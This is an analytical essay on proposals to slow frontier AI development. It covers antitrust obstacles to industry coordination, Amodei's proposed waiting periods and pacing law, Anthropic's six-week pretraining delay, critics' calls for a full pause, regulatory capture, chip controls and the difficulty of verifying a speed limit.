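The record so far partly supports both sides. METR has openly criticised Anthropic's first Risk Report, but Anthropic's redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on how fast the company is progressing, which is the most important question for pacing. A government that chose and paid the evaluators would remove the conflict of interest, though it would still have to decide how much of their evidence to publish.

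### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree to slow down together may violate the US Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing and bare agreements to produce less, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They judge others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

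Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. If the court found that the companies' only purpose was to restrict production, even a compelling safety motive would probably not help them. Companies would face less legal risk if they agreed to fund safety research together and let each set its own timetable, but that agreement would not commit them to slow down. Holland & Knight adds that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such arrangements.

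The law therefore makes it harder to solve Rawls's assurance problem. Each developer might slow down if it knew the others would, and the simplest way to know is for them to agree. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. If a court accepted this claim, executives would have a reason not to disclose the conditions under which they would slow down, although publishing those conditions is one of the few ways to build trust without a contract.

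Amodei asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Altman replied that companies need not wait for either before working on safety. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

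A law that sets the limits itself avoids much of the difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals.

### Five principles and one company's first steps

On 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing five principles for a law and describing what Anthropic was already doing about them.

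| Principle | Proposed law | Anthropic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each new frontier model when training or internal use begins; disclose serious incidents | Has begun assessing its internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders; government power to block models | Voluntary tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier developer | METR staff since October |
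| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a stronger model may help to improve future ones | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | Power to block training or use when abilities pass set thresholds and safety has not kept up | Next model's training delayed by at least six weeks |

He wanted the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they comply with it.

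The waiting period restrains a loop in which each model helps to build a better one. Olle Häggström, a critic of the plan, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that six generations of models separate the start of this loop from a critical level of ability. If the first generation took 96 days to build, each later one took half as long as the one before, and all research stopped during each wait, the six generations would take 96, 48, 24, 12, 6 and 3 days to build.

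| | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 96 | 110 | 156 | 186 |
| Sixth generation | 3 | 17 | 63 | 93 |
| All six | 189 | 273 | 549 | 729 |

The wait between models matters most at the end, when a new model would otherwise appear every few days and nobody would have time to examine it. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*.

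The table overstates the delay, because researchers would keep using the older model during the wait. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gives more careful estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the law would cover every small improvement to a model.

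### The six-week delay

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company used the time mainly to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*. It has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with the results.

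*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Both may be right, since Amodei is measuring how much the company gives up by delaying, and Lifland is measuring how much time the delay gives everyone else. A developer can give up a lot for a step that hardly slows the race. But security work protects the weights even if dangerous models arrive no later, so Lifland's figure leaves out the delay's main benefit.

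### What competition does to the number

Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be right for everyone, yet his company has adopted fewer than 15. Competition could explain this. If a company waited 75 days on each of two successive models while its rivals didn't wait at all, it might fall as much as five months behind, which is more than the usual lead. It would then lose the influence that Amodei's strategy of leading by example depends on.

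Self-interest would explain the same number equally well. Outsiders could tell the two explanations apart by watching whether Anthropic lengthens its wait when its lead grows or when rivals start to wait too. Amodei says the company may add days over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Rivals would learn more from an offer to wait 30 days once a competitor adopted 14, but the subscribers' lawsuit gives Anthropic's lawyers a reason to advise against making one.

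The 14 days are still useful. They give the company practice in keeping a powerful model out of its own research, and they are a more exact promise than most of the goals in its voluntary safety roadmap. Gupta notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though one day's price is weak evidence of how investors viewed it.

Anthropic's requests to Congress are a better test of its sincerity. The draft bill it circulated in the autumn would let the government block a model only by persuading a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the threat would have to be foreseeable and near, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the pacing ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working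 out whether and how to put them into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

That excuse was reasonable for a draft written around the time of the September essay, but it is weaker after November. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and publicly asking Anthropic whether it supports the bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

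### The case for a halt

Häggström compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but he revised this to 85 after the second essay. Either way, he says, "You need to stop the car!" Slowing down helps a driver who will see the edge in time to brake, but nobody knows at what level of ability an AI system would slip out of control.

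Lifland makes the fullest argument. His group expects researchers to need many years, not one or two, to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI helping in the research. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown by the United States alone cannot last long enough. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks American companies should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as they can without losing.

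Lifland's colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield add that regulators cannot approve models one at a time, because scientists have no reliable way to tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would continue as dangerously as before, but "with a stamp of approval". The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on the computing power companies devote to AI research.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Sanders argues that a driver heading for a cliff should "hit the brakes", not just slow down a little.

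Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a one-sided pause, not one that includes China, and asks Amodei to state whether he would want a pause that everyone joined. At Davos in January, Amodei had objected only that such a deal would be hard to enforce. His answer affects how to read his four levels, since the earlier ones are steps towards full pacing only if that is his goal, and otherwise the plan has no stated end.

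The disagreement is mainly about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference, but he says American companies usually lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months. Even that much extra time is longer than the lead, so by his figures the plan needs a longer lead or China's cooperation.

If the United States pauses alone, a rival that keeps going may also take the lead, a danger the regulator's estimates illustrated. Lifland's proposal allows for this by letting companies resume if talks fail, but he has to assume that Washington would recognise the failure quickly and that a paused industry could restart before it lost its lead.

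### Whether the steps protect the leaders

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Gomez fears that a handful of powerful companies in one country would set both the standards and how fast development may go. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally gain control of their regulators and run them for their own benefit. Sinha thinks that requiring certificates at set levels of AI ability would keep the companies in their current order.

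Sinha also sees a weakness in the regulatory capture argument, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company does not usually capture a government that is punishing it. The rules in Anthropic's June policy framework would also exempt small firms. According to Baker Botts, they would apply only to companies that have very large models and either make over $500 million a year from AI or have a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

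The objection fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Certificates favour companies that can afford large compliance departments. A waiting period, at least in Anthropic's version, instead favours companies that are catching up, because only models that advance the frontier have to wait. The complaint about who writes the rules is harder to answer, since Anthropic wrote the first draft of its own bill.

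### Slowing down while keeping a lead

Amodei wants American companies to slow down and also wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sinha considers this a contradiction. Amodei argues that a longer lead over China gives companies room to be careful. Fist, Khan and colleagues agree in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, and add that a longer lead would strengthen the American position in negotiations.

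ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives evidence that the two aims are compatible. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Following saves them effort because they can train on American models' answers and copy methods that already work. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers lose some of that help. Holding back releases would therefore roughly preserve the American lead. Restricting computing power, or the use of AI in research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

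A waiting period is one of the restrictions on research. Unless the company also delays the release, customers can use the new model from the first day, so a Chinese developer could learn from it during the weeks when its maker is barred from using it for research.

The two aims conflict more seriously over trust. The speed limit and full pacing both need China's consent, and the Global Times has already described the plan as a way to hold China back. Chip controls may provide the months that Amodei wants while making it harder to reach the agreement that would extend that time.

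### Checking a speed limit

Amodei models the speed limit on the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but Sinha's point that outsiders can't observe self-improvement counts against the comparison. Amodei concedes that companies might get around limits on computing power and other inputs. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

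The waiting period partly solves this problem. The company's computer records should show whether anyone used a particular model for research before a particular date, so an evaluator inside the company need not estimate how fast research is going. Companies could still argue about which models count. For example, a developer might split one large advance into several small ones and claim that none of them made the model significantly more capable.

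Evaluators can do this only where a company or a government lets them in, and nobody has proposed a way to place them in Chinese laboratories. A complete halt would not be much easier to check, because training a model and serving customers look the same from outside. Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology now, so that governments that distrust each other could later make a deal.

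Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, doubts that a treaty could get through the US Senate. In an interview, Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he predicts that Trump and Xi will negotiate a stop only after an AI accident has killed people. He says the technology Washington would need to confirm that China had stopped does not exist today. If he is right about the timing, governments that delay building it could agree to stop without being able to verify the other side's compliance.
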